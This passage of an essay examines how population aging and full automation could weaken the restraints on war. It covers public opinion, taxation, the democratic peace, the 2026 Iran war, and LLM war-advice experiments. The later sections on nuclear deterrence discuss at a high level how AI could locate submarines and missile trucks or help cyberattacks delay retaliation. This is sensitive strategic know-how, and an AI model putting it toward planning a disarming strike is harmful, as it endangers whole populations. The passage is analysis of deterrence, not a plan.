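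The economists Mark Harrison and Nikolaus Wolf found that states have started more militarized disputes as their economies have grown, which Haas takes as a reason to expect slow-growing countries to be less aggressive. If Haas is right, automation would both free an aging government from a financial constraint and give it the means to use force again. Automation would also undermine the forecast by Brooks and colleagues that aging will prevent China from overtaking the United States, since a shrinking workforce would no longer hold back China's economy.

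### Only children and older voters

Parents with one child may be especially unwilling to risk losing that child in a war. Haas writes that by 2030 close to half of China's people of prime military age will be only children. Every year in the 2010s, parents protested outside the family planning authority in Beijing after losing the only child the government had allowed them. Most of those children had not died in war, but the protests suggest that even an autocracy might fear the parents of dead soldiers.

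Small families would mostly stop discouraging war if robots did the fighting, although each air raid would still leave more parents with no surviving child than in a country of large families. Haas also expects aging countries to worry that losing young people will permanently weaken them. That worry would fade if machines did the work, at least among leaders who saw the young mainly as future workers.

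Older people's preference for peace depends least on labor. The Pew Research Center compared American surveys from the early 1960s to the mid-2000s and found that the elderly were consistently the most wary of using military force. Most people who were old in 1965 had died by 2005, so the difference probably comes more from age than from one generation's experience. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss found that older Chinese people were also less likely than younger ones to say that their country relied too little on military power.

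It is unclear how much of this wariness would survive automation, because the surveys asked about wars with human soldiers. If older people oppose war because they imagine their grandchildren fighting, replacing soldiers with robots might change their minds. If they have become more cautious, or remember how earlier wars turned out, their opposition could last.

The age of a country's leaders may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* examined more than 100,000 pairs of states from 1875 to 2002 and found that older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate militarized disputes. In regimes built around one person, the pattern reversed. However, countries may turn to older leaders in dangerous times, which would make age look more dangerous than it is. *Leader age and international conflict* (Bertoli, Dafoe and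 Trager, 2024) avoided this problem by studying close elections between candidates of very different ages. Countries where the older candidate barely won were much less likely to enter military conflict afterward. This evidence is stronger, but it covers only democracies.

### Fighting before the decline

Aging might also make a powerful country more dangerous for a time. Brands and Beckley (2021), in *China Is a Declining Power*, argue that a rising country can wait because it will be stronger later, but a country that has risen and now expects to fall has to act soon or give up its ambitions. They point to Germany in 1914, whose military chief wanted to fight "while we still stand a chance of victory," and to Japan in 1941. They note that China will lose about 200 million working-age adults between 2020 and 2050.

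In *The Dangers of Peak China* (2023), Beckley says he studied every fast-growing great power that went through a long slowdown in the past 150 years and found that none of them mellowed. But he counts investing and lending abroad as expansion, and Japan responded to its slowdown in the 1970s mainly with trade and diplomacy. He also thinks that force is less likely when world markets are open, and that autocracies are more likely to use it than democracies. Responsible Statecraft (2022), the magazine of a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, questioned his and his co-author's reliance on analogies with 1914 and 1941.

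The analogies to Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 fit an aging country poorly. Both had young populations, and their leaders feared that rivals would out-arm them within two or three years. Haas expects China's workforce to shrink by 23 percent over thirty years. That is less than 1 percent a year, too gradual to create such a deadline. Haas accepts that leaders could be tempted to fight before their armies weaken further, but he expects older citizens to resist. CSIS's *The Graying of the Great Powers* is more pessimistic and concludes that demographic change poses growing threats to security.

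A government with territorial ambitions may be tempted to go to war before its population ages. Automation could remove this temptation, because a government that expects machines to replace its missing workers and soldiers has no demographic reason to hurry. Automation would also weaken the restraint that aging places on such a government. But a country that expected its rivals to automate first could feel much greater pressure to act early, because it might fall behind in years instead of decades.

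### Russia as a hard case

Russia had a median age of about 40 and a fertility rate well below two when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. One invasion cannot refute the theory that aging brings peace, because the theory is only that aging makes war less likely. Russia is also younger in some respects than its median age suggests. So many Russian men die in middle age that the country's life expectancy has never reached 75, which holds down the cost of pensions. A 2013 forecast cited by Haas put public benefits for the elderly in 2040 at 10.9 percent of GDP in Russia, compared with 24.3 percent in Germany.

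Some writers see Russia's aging as a reason for its invasion of Ukraine. *Why global population collapse will keep the wars coming* (2026), an opinion piece in bne IntelliNews, cites a paper from the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, that described the invasion partly as an attempt to seize people as well as land. Russia's removal of Ukrainian children fits that account, but it could also reflect a wish to erase Ukrainian identity. Beckley instead traces Russia's aggression to the economic slowdown after 2008, when commodity prices fell. If Russia wanted people for their labor, full automation would remove that motive, though nationalists might still want to claim Ukrainians as Russians.

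Haas, by contrast, thinks the war may deter other aging states. A shortage of good soldiers did not stop Russia from invading, but it has made the war harder to win. Leaders of aging states with robot armies would have less reason to be deterred, since Russia's difficulties would look like a problem with recruiting people.

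## Public opinion and the consent of citizens

Older voters' wariness of war restrains a government only if it has to listen to them, as Kant expected a republic would have to. Having to fight is only one of the reasons he gives in Perpetual Peace for citizens to hesitate before approving a war. They also have to pay for it out of their own property, repair the damage and carry the debt afterward. A monarch who treats the state as private property gives up no banquets or hunts, and so can go to war for trivial reasons.

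Citizens' reluctance to go to war can keep the peace only if they have some way to act on it. They can vote leaders out, resist the taxes that pay for a war, or refuse to fight in it or make its weapons. A fully automated economy would have no soldiers or weapons workers who could refuse, and most citizens' taxes would be unimportant. Citizens might still be able to vote, so it matters a great deal how much votes can do alone.

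### Whether leaders follow opinion

Governments often do what polls favor, but that doesn't prove that opinion restrains them, since presidents campaign for their wars and voters tend to follow their own party's leaders. To avoid this problem, the political scientists Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo ran an experiment on members of the Israeli parliament, published in 2020. The legislators read about a military crisis, and the researchers randomly varied whether the public favored using force. Legislators were more willing to use force when the public favored it, and they expected serious political damage if they went against the public.

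Voters also influence war by choosing who leads. In the same article, Israeli and American citizens chose among imaginary parties or candidates. Positions on security affected their choices about as much as positions on the economy or religion, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience.

Lin-Greenberg, who ran the drone wargames, found in a separate survey experiment that public opinion also affected how willing American officers were to recommend force. This is a little surprising, because officers are supposed to give military advice and leave politics to others. The finding matters because presidents choose among the options that officers bring them.

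These crises were imaginary, and each came with a clear poll result. A real leader can hope that the public will support a war once the fighting starts, and it often does for a while. Even a victory may not keep a leader in office. George H. W. Bush's approval reached 89 percent after the 1991 Gulf War, but he lost the election the next year, mostly over the economy.

### Peace between democracies

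Democracies fight at most slightly fewer wars than other states, although Kant expected voters to hold their governments back. They have fought many wars against autocracies, and started some of them, but they have almost never fought each other. Political scientists call this pattern the democratic peace. Dean Babst, a criminologist, published the first statistical study of it in 1964, and the political scientist Michael Doyle made it famous in 1983. In a 2017 review of later research, Reiter concluded that democracy causes peace, at least between democracies.

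Kant's argument can't by itself explain why democracies rarely fight each other, because voters also pay for and die in wars against autocracies. Part of the explanation may be that elected leaders especially fear losing a war, and so choose weak opponents. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies won about 93 percent of the wars they started and dictatorships about 60 percent. Two democracies in a dispute may both expect a hard fight and settle. It may also be easier to tell how far a democracy is prepared to go, because opposition parties and newspapers reveal it, and a leader who would lose votes by backing down has a reason not to bluff. In the bargaining model, this reduces disagreement about who would win or hold out longer. Both explanations could still apply if voters were no longer workers or soldiers, as long as elections could really remove a leader.

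Critics question how strong the pattern is. There were few democracies before 1945, so they could have avoided fighting each other by chance. Suppose that 60 wars broke out at random among all pairs of states. If 2 percent of the pairs were pairs of democracies, the chance that no war was between democracies would be 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30 percent. If 5 percent were, the chance would be about 5 percent. The political scientist David Spiro made an objection of this kind in 1994. Chance is a weaker explanation for the decades after 1945, when democracies became common, but many of them were allied with the United States against the Soviet Union, which could also explain the peace between them.

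The number of wars between democracies also depends on how democracy is defined. Doyle accepted states in which only 30 percent of men could vote, while others require at least half of all adults. The 1898 war between Spain and the United States is therefore an exception under some definitions but not others. India and Pakistan both had elected governments when they fought at Kargil in 1999, but Pakistan's generals planned the operation, and how much the prime minister knew is still disputed. Another objection is that peace may come before democracy, since countries with settled borders find it easier to become democratic. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder found that states in transition to democracy are unusually likely to go to war, especially when their institutions are weak.

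The democratic peace survives most of these objections in some form, though it is less certain how much of it democracy causes. Elections may not be the essential part either. Weeks found that autocrats whom a ruling party can remove start disputes about as rarely as democratic leaders do, while dictators with personal control over the party and the army start many more. Leaders seem to be more cautious when someone able to remove them would blame them for a bad war.

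### How borrowing hides the cost

During the Second World War, the number of Americans paying income tax rose from about 4 million to more than 40 million. Harry Truman raised taxes to pay for most of the Korean War. Lyndon Johnson put off a tax increase for Vietnam until 1968, when Congress passed a 10 percent surcharge. The United States has not introduced a broad war tax since, and in May 2003, two months after the invasion of Iraq, Congress cut taxes.

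The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in her 2018 book Taxing Wars that the shift from taxes to borrowing weakened the link between voters and war. People notice a new tax and ask what it is for, while a loan spreads the cost over decades and onto people too young to vote. In experiments in the United States and Britain, Kreps and Gustavo Flores-Macías found that respondents were less willing to support a war funded by taxes than one funded by borrowing.

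Rosella Cappella Zielinski argues in How States Pay for Wars (2016) that leaders decide how to finance a war partly based on its popularity and their fear of inflation. A government is more likely to impose taxes for a war that people already support, so the absence of a war tax can be a sign that a war is unpopular as well as a reason why it continues. In both cases, borrowing lets a government fight without first asking voters for the money.

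Each household's share of a war's cost can be very small. The Pentagon estimated that the 2026 war on Iran had cost $48.3 billion by November, or about $360 for each American household. If the government borrows that $360 at 4.5 percent, the interest is about $16 a year.

### When soldiers and workers refuse

People can also stop a war by withholding their labor. In the spring of 1917, after a disastrous offensive, soldiers in roughly half of the French army's divisions refused to attack, though most went on defending their trenches. The new commander, Philippe Pétain, had some of the leaders shot, but he also gave the men more leave and put off large offensives. In late October 1918, German sailors refused to sail for a last battle against the British. Their revolt spread from the ports, and the Kaiser abdicated on November 9. Germany had already asked for an armistice, so the sailors hastened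 the end of the war more than they caused it.

Workers have also opposed war by refusing to work. In May 1920 London dockers refused to load a ship, the Jolly George, with arms for Poland, which was at war with Soviet Russia. That August British unions threatened a general strike if the government entered the war. Britain stayed out, although Poland's victory outside Warsaw the same month also removed the reason to intervene.

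Such refusals are rare and usually come after years of heavy losses. The possibility of refusal restrains governments more than refusal itself does, because a ruler planning a long war has to consider whether the army will still obey in its third year. Volunteers are less likely to rebel than conscripts, because people who object don't enlist. Objections can also fall far short of mutiny. During the war on Iran, the Center on Conscience & War, which advises American troops who want to leave the military, reported calls from people who objected to an airstrike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

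### The war on Iran as a test

The United States and Israel attacked Iran from the air on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American opinion did not prevent the war. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published the next day, 27 percent of Americans supported the attack, 43 percent opposed it and the rest were unsure. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *One in three American back US, Iran war* reported that approval of the war had stayed below 40 percent since the first strikes, unlike in the opening months of other recent conflicts. In an average of polls, opposition grew from 48 percent in early March to 58 percent by mid-July.

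American deaths can't explain the war's unpopularity. The fighting killed at least 13 American service members and wounded 381 in its first forty days. If Mueller's curves for Korea and Vietnam held for so few casualties, they would predict support of 76 to 81 percent. Yet in a July Washington Post-Ipsos poll, 68 percent said the war had not been worth fighting, a worse result than the Post ever recorded for the Iraq war.

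Americans mostly felt the war through prices. Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and fuel prices rose sharply. The higher prices weakened support for the war in the president's own party. Between May and July, the share of Republicans in Politico's polls who would continue the war even if it raised costs for Americans fell from 46 to 32 percent.

Public opinion may have kept the United States from fighting a large ground war in Iran. In March, 65 percent of Americans expected Donald Trump to order one, and only 7 percent wanted it. He has not done so. However, Iran is mountainous and has about 90 million people, and American generals remember Iraq, so there were also good military reasons not to invade. Pressure from voters could explain the April ceasefire and the June memorandum to end the war, but Iran's ability to close the strait could explain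 them equally well. The fighting resumed in July, when the war was more unpopular than ever.

Lange (2026), in *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump’s Iran war*, reports that in November Democrats won their largest majorities in the House and Senate since at least 2008, in a rebuke over high costs and the war. In a poll of 1,705 adults after the election, 71 percent wanted Congress to pass a law ending the conflict, including 51 percent of Republicans. The new Congress takes office on January 3, more than ten months after the first strikes. Trump can veto such a law, and Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. He also cannot run for president again, so his party bore the electoral losses for his decision.

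Congress has more power over money, but it uses that power late. In June, four months into the war, the administration asked for extra funds in a package that also covered Ebola and aid to farmers (CBS News, *Trump administration asks Congress for $88 billion in supplemental funding*, 2026). At that point, Republican leaders were looking for a way to pay for the war despite Democratic opposition (Caldwell, *Congress Faces Challenges Funding the Iran War Efforts*, 2026). By then the Pentagon had spent much of the money.

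Many Americans who dislike the war would accept more bombing. RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026) reports that approval of military action against Iran slipped in recent months, while a majority wanted to expand the air campaign. In July, CBS News (2026) found that most Americans expected the conflict to last months or years longer, and that Republicans wanted to continue it until Iran made more concessions. An air campaign puts few Americans at risk, and some people may see it as the quickest way to end the war.

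Public opinion can push a democracy toward war as easily as away from it. In Israel, a majority supported the war, so elections gave the government no reason to hold back.

The American case suggests that voters can punish a government for a war much more easily than they can prevent the war, and that a government will start an unpopular war if it expects the war to be short and cheap. A government with a robot army would be more likely to expect that. The rise in fuel prices would still affect people without jobs, perhaps more severely if they lived on fixed payments, but solar power could make the increase much smaller.

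Automation would also make wars easier to hide. The United States, Israel and Iran all restricted information about the damage they suffered, and the American government pressed satellite companies to withhold images. It could not hide the deaths of its soldiers for long because they had families, whereas destroyed robots would have no families to notice their loss.

### The loss of citizens' leverage

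Full automation might leave elections in place while removing the reasons governments have had to respect them. *The Intelligence Curse* by Drago and Laine (2025) gives the longest version of this argument. It starts from the claim that states and companies look after ordinary people because they bring in money, as taxpayers or employees, and because they can threaten the powerful, by voting or revolting. A state that depends on its citizens' earnings has a reason to build schools, keep courts honest and protect free speech, because these make people more productive. That reason disappears if AI does the work.

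The comparison is with rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in OECD countries. Oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether rich countries' budgets become more like these, with AI companies in place of oil. They expect the effect to be stronger than oil's, because oil runs out and needs some people to pump it, and because AI would also replace soldiers and officials.

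Rivalry between states could make the problem worse. If one country taxes its AI companies heavily to support its citizens, it may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Drago and Laine cite research by the political scientist McInnes and colleagues on how military technology has shaped societies. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield, but iron let states arm large parts of the population, and inequality fell. Rivalry could create a vicious circle in which fear of war leads a government to neglect its citizens, who then have less power to restrain it from going to war.

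Gradual Disempowerment, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and others, argues more generally that economies and states have served human interests partly because they could not run without human labor and cooperation. If governments and companies replaced people bit by bit, each doing what seemed sensible at the time, economies and states could stop serving those interests without any coup.

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that armored horsemen favored aristocracy because few people could afford the equipment, and that guns later favored democracy because armies needed masses of men. It adds that wars between great powers became so expensive that only governments with wide popular support could pay for them. Smart weapons made in automated factories could end the need for both mass armies and popular support. Robots would obey orders that soldiers might refuse,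 and surveillance would make dissenters easy to find. The post expects governments to find mass protests easier to ignore, though hackers and saboteurs could still do serious damage.

None of these works is mainly about how wars between states begin, but they bear directly on it. A government that can raise money and armies without its people's help has less to fear from starting a war they oppose. How much less depends on whether voters have ever restrained a government that did not need their help.

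### Oil states, volunteers and retirees

No country has yet been able to do without both workers and soldiers, but several have needed very few of one or the other. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and its active forces now make up about 0.4 percent of the population. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948. Neither country took the vote away from people it no longer needed as soldiers, so the strict claim that democracy depends on mass military service is wrong. But both still needed workers to pay taxes. The American case is less reassuring about war, since the volunteer army has made it easier to fight for years without most families noticing.

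Oil states test the opposite case, because they need soldiers but few taxpayers, and their results vary widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler from the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take these figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think that rulers share the money when they face a serious threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that drones and surveillance would make revolt much less threatening, and that rulers who share out of fear can stop once they are no longer afraid.

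Norway avoided this problem because it was a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. A study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after oil discoveries, but those that were already quite democratic did not. This is the best evidence that rich democracies could survive if their governments stopped depending on taxpayers. It is incomplete, though, because oil never replaced Norway's police, judges or soldiers, and most Norwegians still work.

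The most relevant study on war is by the political scientist Jeff Colgan, who found that oil-exporting states took part in militarized disputes much more often than other states between 1945 and 2001. Revolutionary governments, such as Saddam Hussein's in Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi's in Libya, accounted for the difference. Colgan argues that oil money let these leaders buy off people who might otherwise have punished them for a failed military adventure. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar oil money and did not invade their neighbors. Independence from taxpayers therefore seems to remove a restraint on war without giving leaders a reason to fight. A fully automated state would lose this restraint more completely, so its neighbors' safety would depend on its leaders not wanting anything enough to go to war for it.

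Another reply is that votes never depended on usefulness. Retired people neither work nor fight, yet they are among the most reliable voters, and pensions take a large share of public budgets. People with severe disabilities can vote too. Politicians court these voters because each ballot counts the same. This reply is strong as long as officials count the ballots and leaders accept the result, but retirees have never had to enforce those conditions by themselves. They live among working children and neighbors, and the judges, police officers and soldiers told to carry out an illegal order might refuse. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed.

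A government run by machines could make that kind of refusal impossible. Whoever controlled the machines could then ignore an election and start a war, and neither retirees nor anyone else could stop them.

Many commenters on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* dispute its history. One points out that pikemen, longbowmen and guns had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, centuries before democracy arrived. Another argues that Athens gave power to its heavy infantry because they were trained and fairly rich, while a third credits the rowers of its warships, who were not. Later cases don't fit neatly either, since Prussia had mass conscription but a voting system that favored the rich, and the Soviet Union had an enormous army but no free elections.

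These doubts are reasonable, but they give less reason than they seem to for thinking citizens would keep their leverage. In the best-known rival account, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. Robots would weaken the threat of revolution at least as much as they would reduce the need for soldiers.

Commenters disagree about whether a government with robots could do without its people's consent. One reader argues that no number of robots can protect mines and power lines from a truly hostile population unless the government is willing to kill or expel it. Protests therefore keep their force, because a government that attacks protesters risks having to occupy its own country, and governments lose such struggles perhaps 5 to 20 percent of the time, though that range is a guess. Protesters did topple Nepal's government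 in September 2025. In January 2026, however, Iran's government put down the largest protests in its recent history by killing thousands of people. A government willing to do that already needs much less consent, and with robots it would not have to worry about its troops changing sides.

How much a state needs its citizens' consent to fight also depends on its weapons. Another reader compares an army that relies on middle-class engineers flying cheap drones with one that relies on a few companies' best AI models. The first would need the goodwill of a large group of citizens, while the second would need only a few executives and engineers. Full automation would remove the need for most of those engineers.

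### Machines that advise on war

AI systems could affect decisions about war long before they replaced any voter, by advising the people who make them. If their advice took account of public opinion, it might preserve some of the restraint that public opinion places on leaders. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) tested what a model's advice depends on. Chupilkin wrote five scenarios that resemble recent or feared conflicts, such as the invasion of Iraq and an attack on a self-governing island. In each, the model played the leader of a nuclear power and gave a number from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

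He varied seven facts, each with two settings, giving 128 versions of each scenario. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, answered each version 100 times, for 64,000 answers in all. The average score was 35, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50.

| Change in the scenario | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Domestic support of 65% instead of 25% | +25.6 |
| Chance of victory of at least 70% instead of at most 30% | +22.9 |
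| Universal instead of limited condemnation abroad | −8.9 |
| At least 10,000 of its own troops dead in the first month instead of at most 1,000 | −7.6 |
| Loss of at least 5% of GDP instead of at most 2% | −6.5 |
| At least 10,000 foreign civilians dead in the first month instead of at most 5,000 | −5.7 |
| An opportunity that will soon close | +1.1 |

Public support and the chance of victory had by far the largest effects. Chupilkin's figures imply an average score of about 63 when both were high, 30 when only the chance of victory was high, and 15 when neither was high. He is concerned that civilian deaths had the smallest effect of any cost. That comparison isn't quite fair, because his high setting for civilian deaths was only about twice the low one, while his high setting for military deaths was ten times the low one.

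Costs lowered the score about twice as much when domestic support was high as when it was low. Chupilkin contrasts this with the common view that human leaders worry less about costs when the public is behind them. A simpler explanation, which he also suggests, is that scores without public support were already too low for costs to reduce them much further.

Chupilkin repeated the scenario about a war over a sphere of influence with four other models. High support raised the score in all of them, by anywhere from 1 point in GPT-4o to 19 in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o hardly ever favored war, with an average score of 2, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 39 and gave lower scores when victory was likely. Chupilkin calls the results remarkably consistent, which overstates their agreement. Much stronger models have since replaced all five, so the numbers are a poor guide to what an AI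 adviser would recommend in 2026. A government could still use the method to check an AI adviser before relying on it.

The models presumably responded to public support because people have written so much about leaders who needed it. A model trained to win simulated wars might learn to ignore it. Even a model that weighed public support heavily would depend on the number it was given, and an aide could enter 65 percent instead of 25. A president can also overrule the model's advice. Support for the first strikes on Iran was 27 percent, close to the experiment's low setting.

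Machines that carried out a war could in principle restrain a government more firmly than an adviser could. Their designers could make them refuse to attack another country without a recorded vote of the legislature, so that the army itself enforced the consent Kant required for war. But someone has to be able to update the software, and a government would want to hold that power for emergencies. For now, companies hold some of it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its models was a kind of refusal, but by a firm that voters did not elect. In 1918 thousands of German sailors had to decide for themselves whether to disobey, whereas in an automated navy one person with the right password could decide for every ship.

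## Nuclear weapons and the norm against conquest

Nuclear weapons already let a few people destroy a country. Britain keeps one of its four missile submarines at sea at all times, with a crew of well under 200. Nuclear deterrence needs no mass army and little labor, so it should restrain governments in an automated economy much as it does now. The norm against conquest also seems not to depend on labor, since states can follow it whether people or machines produce the goods. But nuclear deterrence works only if governments fear the deaths of their people, and AI could weaken it by making the weapons easier to find. The norm may depend on strong states having little to gain from conquest, which automation could change.

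### What assured retaliation requires

A government deters an attack by convincing a rival that it would lose more than it could gain by attacking. Nuclear weapons do this well if enough would survive a surprise attack to strike back, an ability strategists call a secure second strike. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that the United States protects this ability by spreading its weapons among silos, submarines and bombers, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks.

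In the bargaining model, nuclear weapons are a very strong restraint on war. Two governments' estimates of one side's chance of winning, p₁ and p₂, cannot differ by more than 1, so (p₁ − p₂) × V can never exceed V, the value of the prize. If the two sides' combined losses from a war would exceed V, disagreement about who would win cannot cause it. Governments can still misjudge how much risk a rival will accept, and Winter-Levy says willingness to take risks matters more than strength in disputes between nuclear powers. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited power to coerce Russia over anything Russia considers vital.

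The losses from a nuclear war deter only leaders who care about them. In 1957 Mao Zedong told communist leaders in Moscow that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would remain and the world would become socialist. American planners came to doubt that Soviet leaders feared civilian deaths most, and in 1980 Jimmy Carter signed a directive that put more weight on threatening the Soviet leadership and its forces.

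An automated state might care even less about its cities, because it would not need the people in them. It could also rebuild faster. If its capital doubled every year, it could recover from a 90 percent loss in about 3.3 years. Retaliation would still leave it far behind an undamaged rival, and would still threaten its leaders' lives and their hold on the country. But retaliation would do much less to deter a ruler who cared about neither rivals nor citizens, especially one with a bunker 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit.

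People also matter in the chain of command. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. Zatsepina (2026) argues in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that bringing AI into such decisions adds speed, opacity and bias, which undermines the assumption that fear of destruction makes governments cautious. Horowitz (2026) expects the danger to depend on how confident governments are that they could strike back after an attack, since confident governments have less reason to hand decisions to fast machines.

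### What the record can show

Nuclear deterrence is the usual explanation for why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought an all-out war, and *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib 2025) calls it central to that success. The statistical support for this is weaker than one might expect. In 2009 the political scientist Robert Rauchhaus found that two nuclear-armed states were much less likely to fight a war with each other, but more likely to have smaller clashes. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reexamined the question in 2015 with methods they considered better suited to rare events and found no significant difference in either wars or smaller clashes.

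There are too few cases to show whether nuclear weapons prevent war. Nine countries have them, which makes 36 pairs, with a combined total of roughly 1,450 years in which both members were armed. If an ordinary pair of rivals had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war in any year, that many years would produce one or two wars on average, even if nuclear weapons had no effect. There has been one, between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999. Many of the pairs, such as Britain and France, also had no reason to fight. The case for deterrence therefore rests more on its logic and on the caution of leaders in crises, such as Kennedy and Khrushchev over Cuba in 1962, than on the number of wars.

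Kargil also illustrates the stability–instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder described in 1965. If both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel safer starting a small conventional one. Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, and India fought back without crossing the line that divides the region. Russia's invasion of Ukraine fits the paradox differently. Fear of nuclear war has helped keep NATO's armies out, so Russia can fight a large conventional war without facing them.

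Automation could make the paradox worse. Nuclear weapons restrain small wars only because those wars might escalate, so governments also need other reasons to avoid them, such as the deaths of their soldiers. With robot armies, two nuclear powers could fight over a border province with few casualties. Each would have to guess how many machines the other could lose before it considered using a nuclear weapon.

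### Finding submarines and missile trucks

AI could weaken deterrence even if people still did all the work. An attacker could use it to find a rival's weapons and destroy them before they launched, to disable the systems that carry the order to retaliate, or to shoot down the missiles that survived. RAND, an American research organization, held workshops on these dangers in 2017 and warned in its report that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles "might substantially undermine a state's sense of security" (quoted in Government Executive, 2018). A government might respond by building more weapons or even by striking first. RAND thought AI was more likely to tempt people to take such risks than to start a war by itself, according to *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018).

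Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. AI might still detect a faint trace by combining sonar with readings of the magnetic field and satellite images of the water's surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) proposes constellations of radar and laser satellites. Radar satellites can pick up the wakes of moving submarines in some conditions, and Pimpale says laser satellites could detect submarines within 200 meters of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. Winter-Levy thinks this would take an enormous number of drones, and a navy could confuse the search by playing recordings of submarines underwater.

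Missile trucks look more vulnerable. The United States probably collects far more images and signals than its analysts can read, and a model trained on pictures of the launchers that China parades through Beijing could help search this material. An attacker that knew only a truck's approximate position could bombard the small area around it with nuclear warheads. But China could cheaply counter this by hanging netting over roads, building decoys and driving the trucks faster.

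Command systems are harder to judge because nobody outside governments knows how well they would resist a cyberattack. The American system alone has more than 150 parts, some of them very old. AI could help hackers delay an order to retaliate, which might give an attacker time to hunt for the remaining missiles. It could also help defenders find security flaws before hackers do. Destroying the leadership might not be enough to prevent retaliation. British nuclear-armed submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government no longer exists, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

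### Cheap missile defense

Missile defense has failed to protect large countries mainly because attacking is cheaper than defending. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. If AI did most of the design and testing, he argues, the leading country might build interceptors for $100,000, and stopping a missile would cost less than building one.

His own figures suggest that automating office work alone would not bring this about. At Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American launch companies, research, development and administration make up 49 to 69 percent of spending. If AI did all of that for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Full automation could do that, since machines would also weld the parts and mine the metal. But if the rival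 had automated too, its missiles would cost a tenth as much, and the attacker's advantage would return.

A defense would also need a great many space-based interceptors, because most of them are on the wrong side of the planet at any moment. A panel of the American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that stopping ten North Korean missiles launched together would take about 16,000 interceptors. At $100,000 each, the interceptors would cost $1.6 billion, against $10 million for the missiles. The cost comparison is more favorable to an attacker that had already destroyed most of the other side's arsenal, since the few surviving missiles might launch from different places at different times, and the same satellites could deal with each in turn.

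Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to retaliate. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and a government could also smuggle a bomb into an enemy's harbor.

### Why a first strike would remain a gamble

An attacker trying to destroy a country's nuclear arsenal has to find every launcher at once. Suppose the country has 5 submarines at sea and 50 missile trucks, and an AI system has an independent 99 percent chance of locating each one in time. The chance of locating all 55 is 0.99⁵⁵, or about 58 percent. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. At 99.9 percent per target, the chance of locating all 55 would rise to about 95 percent, but no president could check that figure beforehand, because nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on another country's entire arsenal.

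The same technology can help the defender hide. Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI could offset better surveillance by making military deception more effective. His colleague Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends that the American military use AI for deception and cyber resilience, among other things. Predictions that technology will end mutually assured destruction also have a long history. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* dates one prominent warning to 2006, and no government has attempted a disarming strike since.

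Strategists and policymakers still disagree about how much of an enemy's arsenal a first strike must destroy to be useful. Many academic strategists think that destroying 90 percent is pointless if the rest could still ruin the attacker. But American policy has long aimed at limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If a government holds that view, AI could make its threats more credible even without making a perfect strike possible. Pimpale adds that accurate missiles with small warheads might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken the moral taboo against using them.

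Both sides of the debate worry about rapid progress. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that retaliation will probably stay secure if progress is gradual enough for governments to adapt. An attacker that covered the ocean with sensors would give its rival years of warning, but one that got better at reading the images it already had might give none. A rapid breakthrough could therefore leave a country vulnerable until it adapted, and fear of such a breakthrough could tempt a government to strike before its rival gained the lead. Even a successful defense carries risks. Missile trucks that move faster have more accidents, and officers with authority to launch on their own might do so by mistake.

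I think the case for secure retaliation is stronger than the case against it, if the rivals have similar levels of technology.

 Pimpale's scenario needs a large gap between them, and a country with no weapons of its own gets nothing from the argument either way.

### Conquest since 1945

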